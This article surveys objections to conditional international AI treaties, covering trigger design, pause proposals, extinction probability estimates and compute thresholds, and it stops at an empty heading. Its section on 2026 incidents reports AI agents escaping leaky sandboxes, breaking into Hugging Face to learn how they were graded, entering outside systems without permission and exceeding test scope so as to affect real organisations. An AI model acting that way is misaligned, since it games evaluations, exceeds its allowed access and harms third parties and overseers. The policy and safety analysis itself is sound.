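# Objections that conditional international AI treaties are premature or counterproductive

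## What conditional AI treaties propose and who objects

A conditional AI treaty is an agreement between states whose strictest duties apply only once a stated condition is met. Signatories would take on lighter duties at once, such as testing the most capable AI models, and promise to stop or restrict development if a danger sign appears. This sign, called the trigger, might be a test result or a formal finding by a government institute. It activates a pause, which halts the development of models above a set limit until the risk is acceptable. No state has signed such a treaty, so the argument is about drafts and essays, and most of the objections are predictions about what those drafts would do in practice.

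The idea of a conditional AI treaty began as a compromise. Campaign groups such as PauseAI wanted a treaty that would immediately halt the development of advanced AI worldwide. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed milder "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science*, which would take effect only if testers found certain dangerous abilities in a leading model. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction, turned this into a proposal for states in a November 2024 essay for *Time*.

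Barten agreed with opponents of an immediate halt that human-level AI might still be a long way off and that the technology could do a lot of good in the meantime. But another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, and it would then be too late to start negotiating. Barten therefore argued that states should sign a treaty beforehand, and that its most demanding part should take effect only when AI comes "too close to loss of control", meaning the point where people can no longer correct or stop it.

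### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, part by part

In March 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) turned the essay's proposal into a list of provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They reviewed the proposals of the previous two years and built a treaty largely from the parts on which those proposals agreed. They prefer an international agreement to national laws because the supply chain for AI chips crosses borders, the harms would too, and competing states may neglect safety.

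The treaty would apply only to models whose training compute passes a threshold. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is fairly easy to observe because large training runs need specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Passing the threshold would trigger inspections rather than stop the project, which is why the threshold serves as an "initial filter". Scholefield and colleagues name no figure (earlier proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP) and leave AI safety institutes to set the threshold, revise it, and supplement it with other measures. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to identify their customers and report how much each one uses.

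An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain, the United States, Japan and several others had one by early 2025. China had no single official institute, but five Chinese organisations did similar work. Under the treaty, these institutes would test a model during its development, at intervals they approve, and with much deeper access than an ordinary user has. The fullest access lets testers examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and train it further. Such access may require security clearance, so an institute might be able to run the deepest tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. Accredited private auditors would assess how well the developer guards its models against theft and how seriously its staff and managers take risk.

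Under the 2025 paper's proposal, if the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states must make sure that its developer pauses work on that model. Barten's essay proposed a broader pause, with each state halting any potentially unsafe training within its borders once AI in general came too close to loss of control. The criticism that the treaty would freeze a whole field therefore fits the essay better than the paper.

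The paper is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. It calls for the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it then requires a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on them. If the testers are unsure about a model, it fails the first standard but does not trigger a pause. Such cases could be common, given that Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science.

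The acceptable level of risk is also unsettled. Barten suggested that a company could continue developing a general-purpose model if it showed that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, and gave this as the level that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The later paper does not repeat the number. It would let institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a stated level, and it cites as an example the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 a year. There is no separate rule for ending a pause. Since a pause is imposed because the risk is unacceptable, it would presumably last until the institutes find the risk acceptable, however long that takes.

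The treaty would cover civilian and military models, both public and private, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective. They make no exception for an international research laboratory, which several rival drafts would allow to continue above the limit. Barten's essay exempts systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling or drug discovery. The treaty does not cover mass unemployment, extreme inequality or damage to the climate. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes some of these risks as hugely important and suggests a later framework convention for them.

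If the treaty were in force today, every frontier developer (a company or state body that builds the most capable models of its time) would face audits, and cloud companies would have to report on their customers. Nobody would have to pause until an institute made the necessary finding. Barten wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was far below the level of danger and that the treaty would not affect it. That judgement was about models that are now two years old and does not necessarily apply to current ones.

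### Stopping first, or only slowing down

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let development continue until someone finds danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, instead proposes that states stop first and resume only after evidence of safety. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

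Their November 2025 draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. The draft would also limit some kinds of research, but people could keep using existing models. A council of the United States and China, open to later members, would govern the arrangement.

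Scher and colleagues leave the terms for lifting the halt open to debate but suggest some. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a record of success over years. Experts should agree on which methods would work for superintelligence. There should be strong controls on misuse, and further development should take place in a cautious, globally monitored project. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

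Scher and colleagues answer readers who ask "why not wait and pause later?" with what is in effect a criticism of Barten's design. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a treaty that waits for signs of danger may act too late. Once a dangerous model exists, states must control who runs it as well as control training, and that takes much more invasive measures. While states wait, chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up some benefits of AI, surrenders the American lead and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, so they offer a version in stages.

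This agreement would restrict AI training from its first day. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, so developers could not lawfully train even a new model with that much compute.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a halt but wants to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons he came round to this view. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei thinks it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that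 behaves no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that the team can check safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
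2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verification.

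Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The forecaster Daniel Eth, whose explanation appears in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to it. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

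So far the plan binds only Anthropic, through the company's own promises. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Some who favour an international agreement think this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China.

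### Three groups of critics

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is better for people and that the law should not slow it. They expect AI to become very powerful and want to hurry for that reason, because they believe every year of delay postpones new medicines and economic growth. They see even a pause that has not yet been triggered as a threat to investment and research.

Holders of the normal technology view follow the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, people can keep under control. They expect society to adopt AI gradually and have time to correct mistakes. They would focus on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

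Some scholars of AI ethics object for a different reason. They study the harms AI systems already cause through biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They suspect that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from these harms and makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. Most of them want more regulation of AI, but of a different kind.

These critics disagree about AI itself, so they do not form a coalition, and their objections do not combine into a single case against a treaty. If the accelerationists are right about how much AI will soon be able to do, the normal technology view is wrong about how much time there is to adjust. Many ethics scholars would dispute both the accelerationists' forecasts and their trust in the companies. Someone who rejects the treaty because AI is too weak to be dangerous cannot consistently also reject it because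 a pause would forgo superhuman medicine.

### Premature or counterproductive

The objections that a treaty is premature and that it is counterproductive are often conflated. Critics who call a treaty premature think states should wait, and then perhaps agree, because the danger is still unproven or because nobody yet knows how to write the rules. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, compared the debate on existential risk to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. This kind of objection is temporary, since jets did eventually need safety rules. Critics who call a treaty counterproductive think the treaty itself causes harm, for instance by making states race. That objection may hold even if the danger is real, so better evidence of danger does not necessarily answer it.

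Amodei has argued both that a pause would be premature and that it would be counterproductive. Amodei writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and nobody could say what to do with the extra time. By Amodei's own account, that objection no longer applies, because current models are rich material for study. In the November essay, Amodei argues that a pause would be counterproductive because it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would forgo great benefits. Neither point depends on AI being harmless.

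A conditional treaty addresses much of the objection that it is premature, since it postpones the pause until there is evidence. A critic must then argue that it is too early even to sign, or to decide what will count as evidence. Scholefield and colleagues partly address this argument too. They think that security audits, reporting by cloud companies and a system for reporting incidents could start soon, while tests and chip-based monitoring need more research, and they accept that the public may respond only after concrete harm. The conditional form is less of a defense against the objection that a treaty would be counterproductive, because audits cost money from the first day and a developer who expects a pause has a motive to hurry before it comes.

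| Objection | Kind | Part of the treaty it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is speculative | Premature | The reason for signing: that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for |
| Nobody can yet write a sound trigger | Premature | The compute threshold and the institutes' tests |
| The rules protect leading companies and countries | Counterproductive | Audits and reporting duties, which large developers can best afford and may help to write |
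| The rules restrict open research and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) | Counterproductive | Control over models above the threshold, including copies that no one can recall |
| The treaty speeds up the race | Counterproductive | The prospect of a pause, and the moment when it ends |
| Delay costs more than it saves, and resilience would protect people better | Counterproductive | The pause itself |
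| Present harms lose attention | Counterproductive | The treaty's scope, which leaves out jobs, inequality and the environment |

Amodei's essays have revived the worry about leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) warns against using Anthropic's alarm as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. Doubts about detecting cheating are a separate objection, because a treaty that states could verify perfectly might still be premature or harmful.

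## Speculative risk as a ground for waiting

LeCun's remark about turbojets expresses the simplest of these objections, that nobody has shown the danger is real. The argument is that a state should limit what people may do only when it can give them good evidence of harm. On this view, the evidence that people will lose control of AI, with catastrophic results, is weak, so states should wait for better evidence before they bind themselves.

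Someone can agree that the evidence of risk is weak and still want a conditional treaty. To oppose signing on that ground, a critic must assume that waiting does little harm, because the evidence will arrive while there is still time to act on it. The critic must also treat signing itself as a restriction that needs strong evidence, even though the pause may never take effect. Most replies dispute these two assumptions.

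### The normal technology view

The fullest case that the evidence is weak is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It distinguishes between methods, applications and adoption, which people tend to lump together. Methods, such as large language models, can improve very fast. Applications, the products that use those methods, take longer because developers have to make them reliable outside the laboratory. Adoption is slower still because people and organisations must change how they work.

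Much of their evidence is historical. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours through a loop of practice and correction. Driverless cars improved through much the same loop, but it took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. There are good reasons to adopt AI cautiously. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

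Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the benefits and harms of AI come mainly from deploying it, so faster progress in methods does not directly affect either. If they are right, a pause on training restricts the wrong activity, and regulators can concentrate on deployment, which moves more slowly.

They are confident about control for related reasons. They accept that AI capability may grow indefinitely, but think people can keep it from turning into power. The account they criticise holds that growing capability gives AI systems power, which leads to loss of control. Engineers already have many ways to limit that power: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and the rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. They argue that companies will mostly want such controls, because badly controlled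 AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can fill the gaps. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A system that could talk its operators into anything would be much harder to contain.

A misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user, although nobody meant harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and research could show that it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was already either zero or 100%, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense,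 because it depends on events that have not happened yet and more observation will probably not settle it.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer reasons to expect a reassuring answer about speculative risks. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. But a cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because defenders can examine the inside of the system.

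On this definition, calling a risk "speculative" means that nobody knows yet but somebody could find out, not that the risk is small. That is a reason to investigate further, and a treaty that first requires tests and reports is one way to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, through transparency rules and incident reporting, though they oppose limits on who may build AI and would put resilience first.

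Their claim that research could settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk is also in tension with their view that evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences between the two camps. If that view is right, anyone waiting for evidence that convinces both camps will probably wait indefinitely. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not make AI continuous with past technologies, but it says the policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

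### Probabilities of extinction

Estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI are often used in place of evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for these estimates.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no such comparison group. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people could control it.

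Theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests let them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, nobody has a comparable model of technical progress or of how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, but they start from shaky assumptions about the brain and don't address control.

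The remaining evidence is expert judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in forecasting, tried to persuade one another, but few participants changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the middle half of their answers ran from practically zero to 1%.

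A policymaker also cannot simply trust whoever has the best record, because records reveal almost nothing about skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1% of events fall below that floor. On those events, the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes the second forecaster by an amount on the order of 0.01, so the average gap between the two is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

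Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce them. Because the stakes are so large, even a small error in the probability greatly changes the expected harm. In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as much as 80 million certain deaths, which would justify almost any restriction. Bengio reasons in much this way, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction is "not acceptable".

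One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, with no past frequency or theory behind it. They argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom to justify the risk estimate, and that they themselves therefore need not examine reasons why forecasters might have guessed too low. That is a position in political philosophy, and it does not make the risk smaller. It is also less persuasive when the danger would fall on people who never agreed to bear it.

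A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a more practical reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that explicit probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement scenarios and other qualitative tools.

These objections damage Barten's suggested risk limit of 0.002% a year more than the rest of the proposal. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, no company could show that its model met that limit. Their example would need more than 10¹⁸ forecasts if its floor were 0.002% instead of 1%. A state can still sign a conditional treaty without agreeing on the odds of extinction.

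### LeCun and the incidents of 2026

LeCun doubts the danger for a different reason. He expects engineers to make AI safe in the ordinary course of building it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) reports that LeCun dismissed the idea that people might accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes them. He said humans are not stupid enough to give "infinite power" to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are computer environments sealed off from the outside world.

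The turbojet comparison, which Barten quoted in Time, adds an objection about timing, since there was no turbojet to make safe in 1920. Barten in effect answered with a conditional treaty, because one signed in 1920 that applied only to working jets would have burdened nobody. The comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from failures, as they do from air crashes. With loss of control, they can do so only if the first serious failure is small enough to survive.

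Several sandboxes failed in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without permission during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

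LeCun is unmoved by the incidents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling them "totally preventable". He said the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun's account is at least half right for Hugging Face and the four Anthropic cases, since proper isolation would have stopped them. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. LeCun's account fits a case at Britain's AI Security Institute less well. The testers there deliberately allowed internet access, which was their normal practice at the time, and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the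 intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. One could still blame the testers for giving a model a live connection with its cyber safeguards off, which the institute no longer does as standard, but nobody had asked the model to do what it did.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models' alignment: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents about earlier models.

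LeCun's explanation also makes his 2023 argument, that sandbox testing was a reason not to worry, much weaker if leading laboratories build leaky sandboxes. The incidents may well have been preventable, but the companies did not prevent them. At an event in Seoul eleven days after the Fortune interview, LeCun spoke against slowing AI development. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that no all-powerful system can suddenly appear because progress comes gradually across many fields. He also returned to his comparison with jets, saying that developing AI is safer than building them if people set proper safety standards. That claim is reasonable, but it gives states a reason to agree on such standards.

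LeCun thinks the warnings do harm too. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, objects to talk of extinction much as the ethics scholars do. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the fear of extinction by 2030 but says many other risks are real.

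None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. It is hard to say whether they count as loss of control, because the term has no settled meaning. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss the subject at length do not first establish what control is. A sceptic can therefore call the incidents security failures, while a worried observer can look at the same facts and call them early losses of control.

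### What signing early costs

Advocates of a conditional treaty reply that signing early costs little if the danger never appears. A made-up example shows the reasoning. Suppose a pause costs 100 units, upkeep of the treaty (tests, audits and reports) costs 2, and the trigger has a 10% chance of firing. Then:

expected cost = 2 + (0.10 × 100) = 12

An immediate ban costs the full 100. The conditional treaty has a lower expected cost as long as the chance of the trigger firing is below 98%, so the comparison does not depend on a precise estimate of that chance.

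But people who call the danger speculative want to wait rather than impose a ban, and in this example waiting imposes no burden. To be better than waiting, the treaty has to prevent more than 12 units of expected harm. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, the treaty has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.12 percentage points. Nobody can say with any confidence whether a treaty would achieve even this seemingly small reduction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations altogether, because nobody can measure the benefits that people would forgo under a restriction, and because they do not think a loss of liberty can be valued in the same way as other losses.

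The example also assumes that the trigger works. A false alarm would impose a needless pause, while a missed danger would leave states with the upkeep costs and no protection, which is one reason Scher and colleagues prefer to stop first. The cost of a pause is also unlikely to stay at 100, since it would rise with every year the pause lasted and as more firms came to depend on new models. The 10% probability depends on how strictly the institutes judge the tests and on how developers behave once they know a pause may come, so it could be higher, and at 50% the expected cost would be 52.

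The most important omission in the case for waiting is how long a treaty takes to negotiate compared with how much warning states will have. If negotiations take three years and a dangerous ability leads to disaster within a year of appearing, states that wait for evidence will have no treaty when they need one. If the danger instead builds over a decade, they can wait and lose little. Critics and advocates who agree on the odds of catastrophe could still disagree about signing because they expect different amounts of warning.

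### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do may leave society unprepared, or make the harm impossible to avert. Narayanan and Kapoor open their 2024 essay by conceding that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

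The first edition of the international report, from January 2025, mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. One is the if-then commitment, which Barten's treaty extends from developers to states, and the other is to make developers show that a model is safe before they release it. The treaty does not remove the dilemma, because the institutes will still have to decide how much evidence is enough to impose a pause, but the states will have finished negotiating by then.

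The sceptics have more in common with the people they criticise than one might expect. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists what they agree on:

- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. People should treat every system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
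- Independent auditors should regularly test the most capable systems, both during training and at the end of it.
- Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

The statement includes, in some form, much of what the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require on its first day, but it does not include a pause or call for a treaty. The best-known sceptics therefore give little support to the idea that it is too early for audits and reports, though they do resist a commitment to pause.

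In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their normal technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if a company built and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also think they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

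### How the predictions have fared

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that two parts of their normal technology view have done badly in 2026. They write that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. The year's best-known incidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved. This weakens the argument that treaty rules on development are aimed at the wrong target because serious harm comes only from use.

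They think events have also borne out the prediction that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still doing little damage. The rogue agents of 2026 were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is fair, though early warnings help only if someone is looking for them, and Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed in the company's own records for about seven months. If warnings do keep coming early, that strengthens the case for a conditional treaty against those who would stop first, because a trigger would have something to detect, but it also strengthens the case for waiting.

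The evidence on recursive self-improvement is mixed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of its research and development AI performs. It estimated that the share Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

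Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both companies' figures are self-reported and use measures the companies chose, and neither figure shows how much sooner the next model will be ready.

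In a Substack note replying to Anthropic's chart, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, let alone an intelligence explosion. He pointed to software engineering, where many companies now let AI write almost all their code. They still need engineers, they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects research to go the same way, because people will still handle the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely. On Anthropic's scale, the highest level of automation was still at zero. The software example supports the claim that adoption lags behind methods, though a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI has fewer outside customers and institutions to wait for than most industries.

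Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

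In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's extinction estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do. They also wrote that forecasts of AI milestones are a fairer test of skill than forecasts of extinction. In these results, the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts on the milestones, which weakens the case for favoring their extinction estimates. The AI experts' higher estimates could still be wrong, since skill at predicting revenue may not carry over to predicting extinction. But the results make it riskier to assume that there will be plenty of time.

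The 2025 joint statement, which the *AI 2027* team co-wrote, was also too cautious on one point. It predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, a forecast that has already failed in mathematics. When LeCun said in Seoul that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, even he made an exception for mathematics and software.

It is too early to judge the central economic prediction, that AI will transform the economy over decades. The incidents and the research figures also don't test the predictions about elections and persuasion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July 2026, Narayanan maintained that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He goes further in the Substack note, where he writes that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself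 without enough points for human oversight, is arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. Such a loop is close to what Barten means by a trigger, although Narayanan does not propose a treaty.

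## Setting the trigger before the facts are known

People who accept that AI may become dangerous can still think it is too early to write the rules. A conditional treaty needs a trigger that officials can measure, but the available measures are only loosely related to danger, and that relationship changes as developers find better methods. Treaties are also slow to change. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they concluded the START arms control treaty in 1991. If a measure becomes outdated faster than states can amend the treaty, they will be holding companies to a limit that covers harmless models or misses dangerous ones. Companies could then cite their compliance as proof of safety, and governments might feel less need to do anything else.

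### Numbers for training compute

Most draft treaties start from a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues collected threshold figures from a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to cap compute worldwide, another by Tolga Bilge, a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify states, and the campaign group PauseAI.

| Proposed by | Threshold (FLOP) | Other features of their proposals |
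|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Above 10²⁴, only an international consortium may develop models |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Above this, only a joint international laboratory may develop models; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, nobody may |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Firms need a licence for training runs above a threshold |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | The threshold also takes in a model's number of parameters and whether it should exceed GPT-4 |

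The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed all of them except PauseAI's. National lawmakers mostly chose higher numbers. The European Union's AI Act puts models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a special class for systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have used the same threshold.

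In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds. These thresholds rest on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more compute. Hooker argued that scaling laws are a weak guide to risk because they are regularities in past data, not physical laws. She concluded that thresholds as lawmakers were then writing them would probably fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. At the time, this was largely a warning about the future.

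It has since come true for the 10²⁶ figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. A regulator relying on outside estimates would therefore usually have overestimated the models' compute, in addition to using the wrong threshold. backslashN (2026) writes in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

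The treaty proposals have held up better than the national laws, since a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still exceed every threshold in the table, though the margin is shrinking.

### How fast a threshold decays

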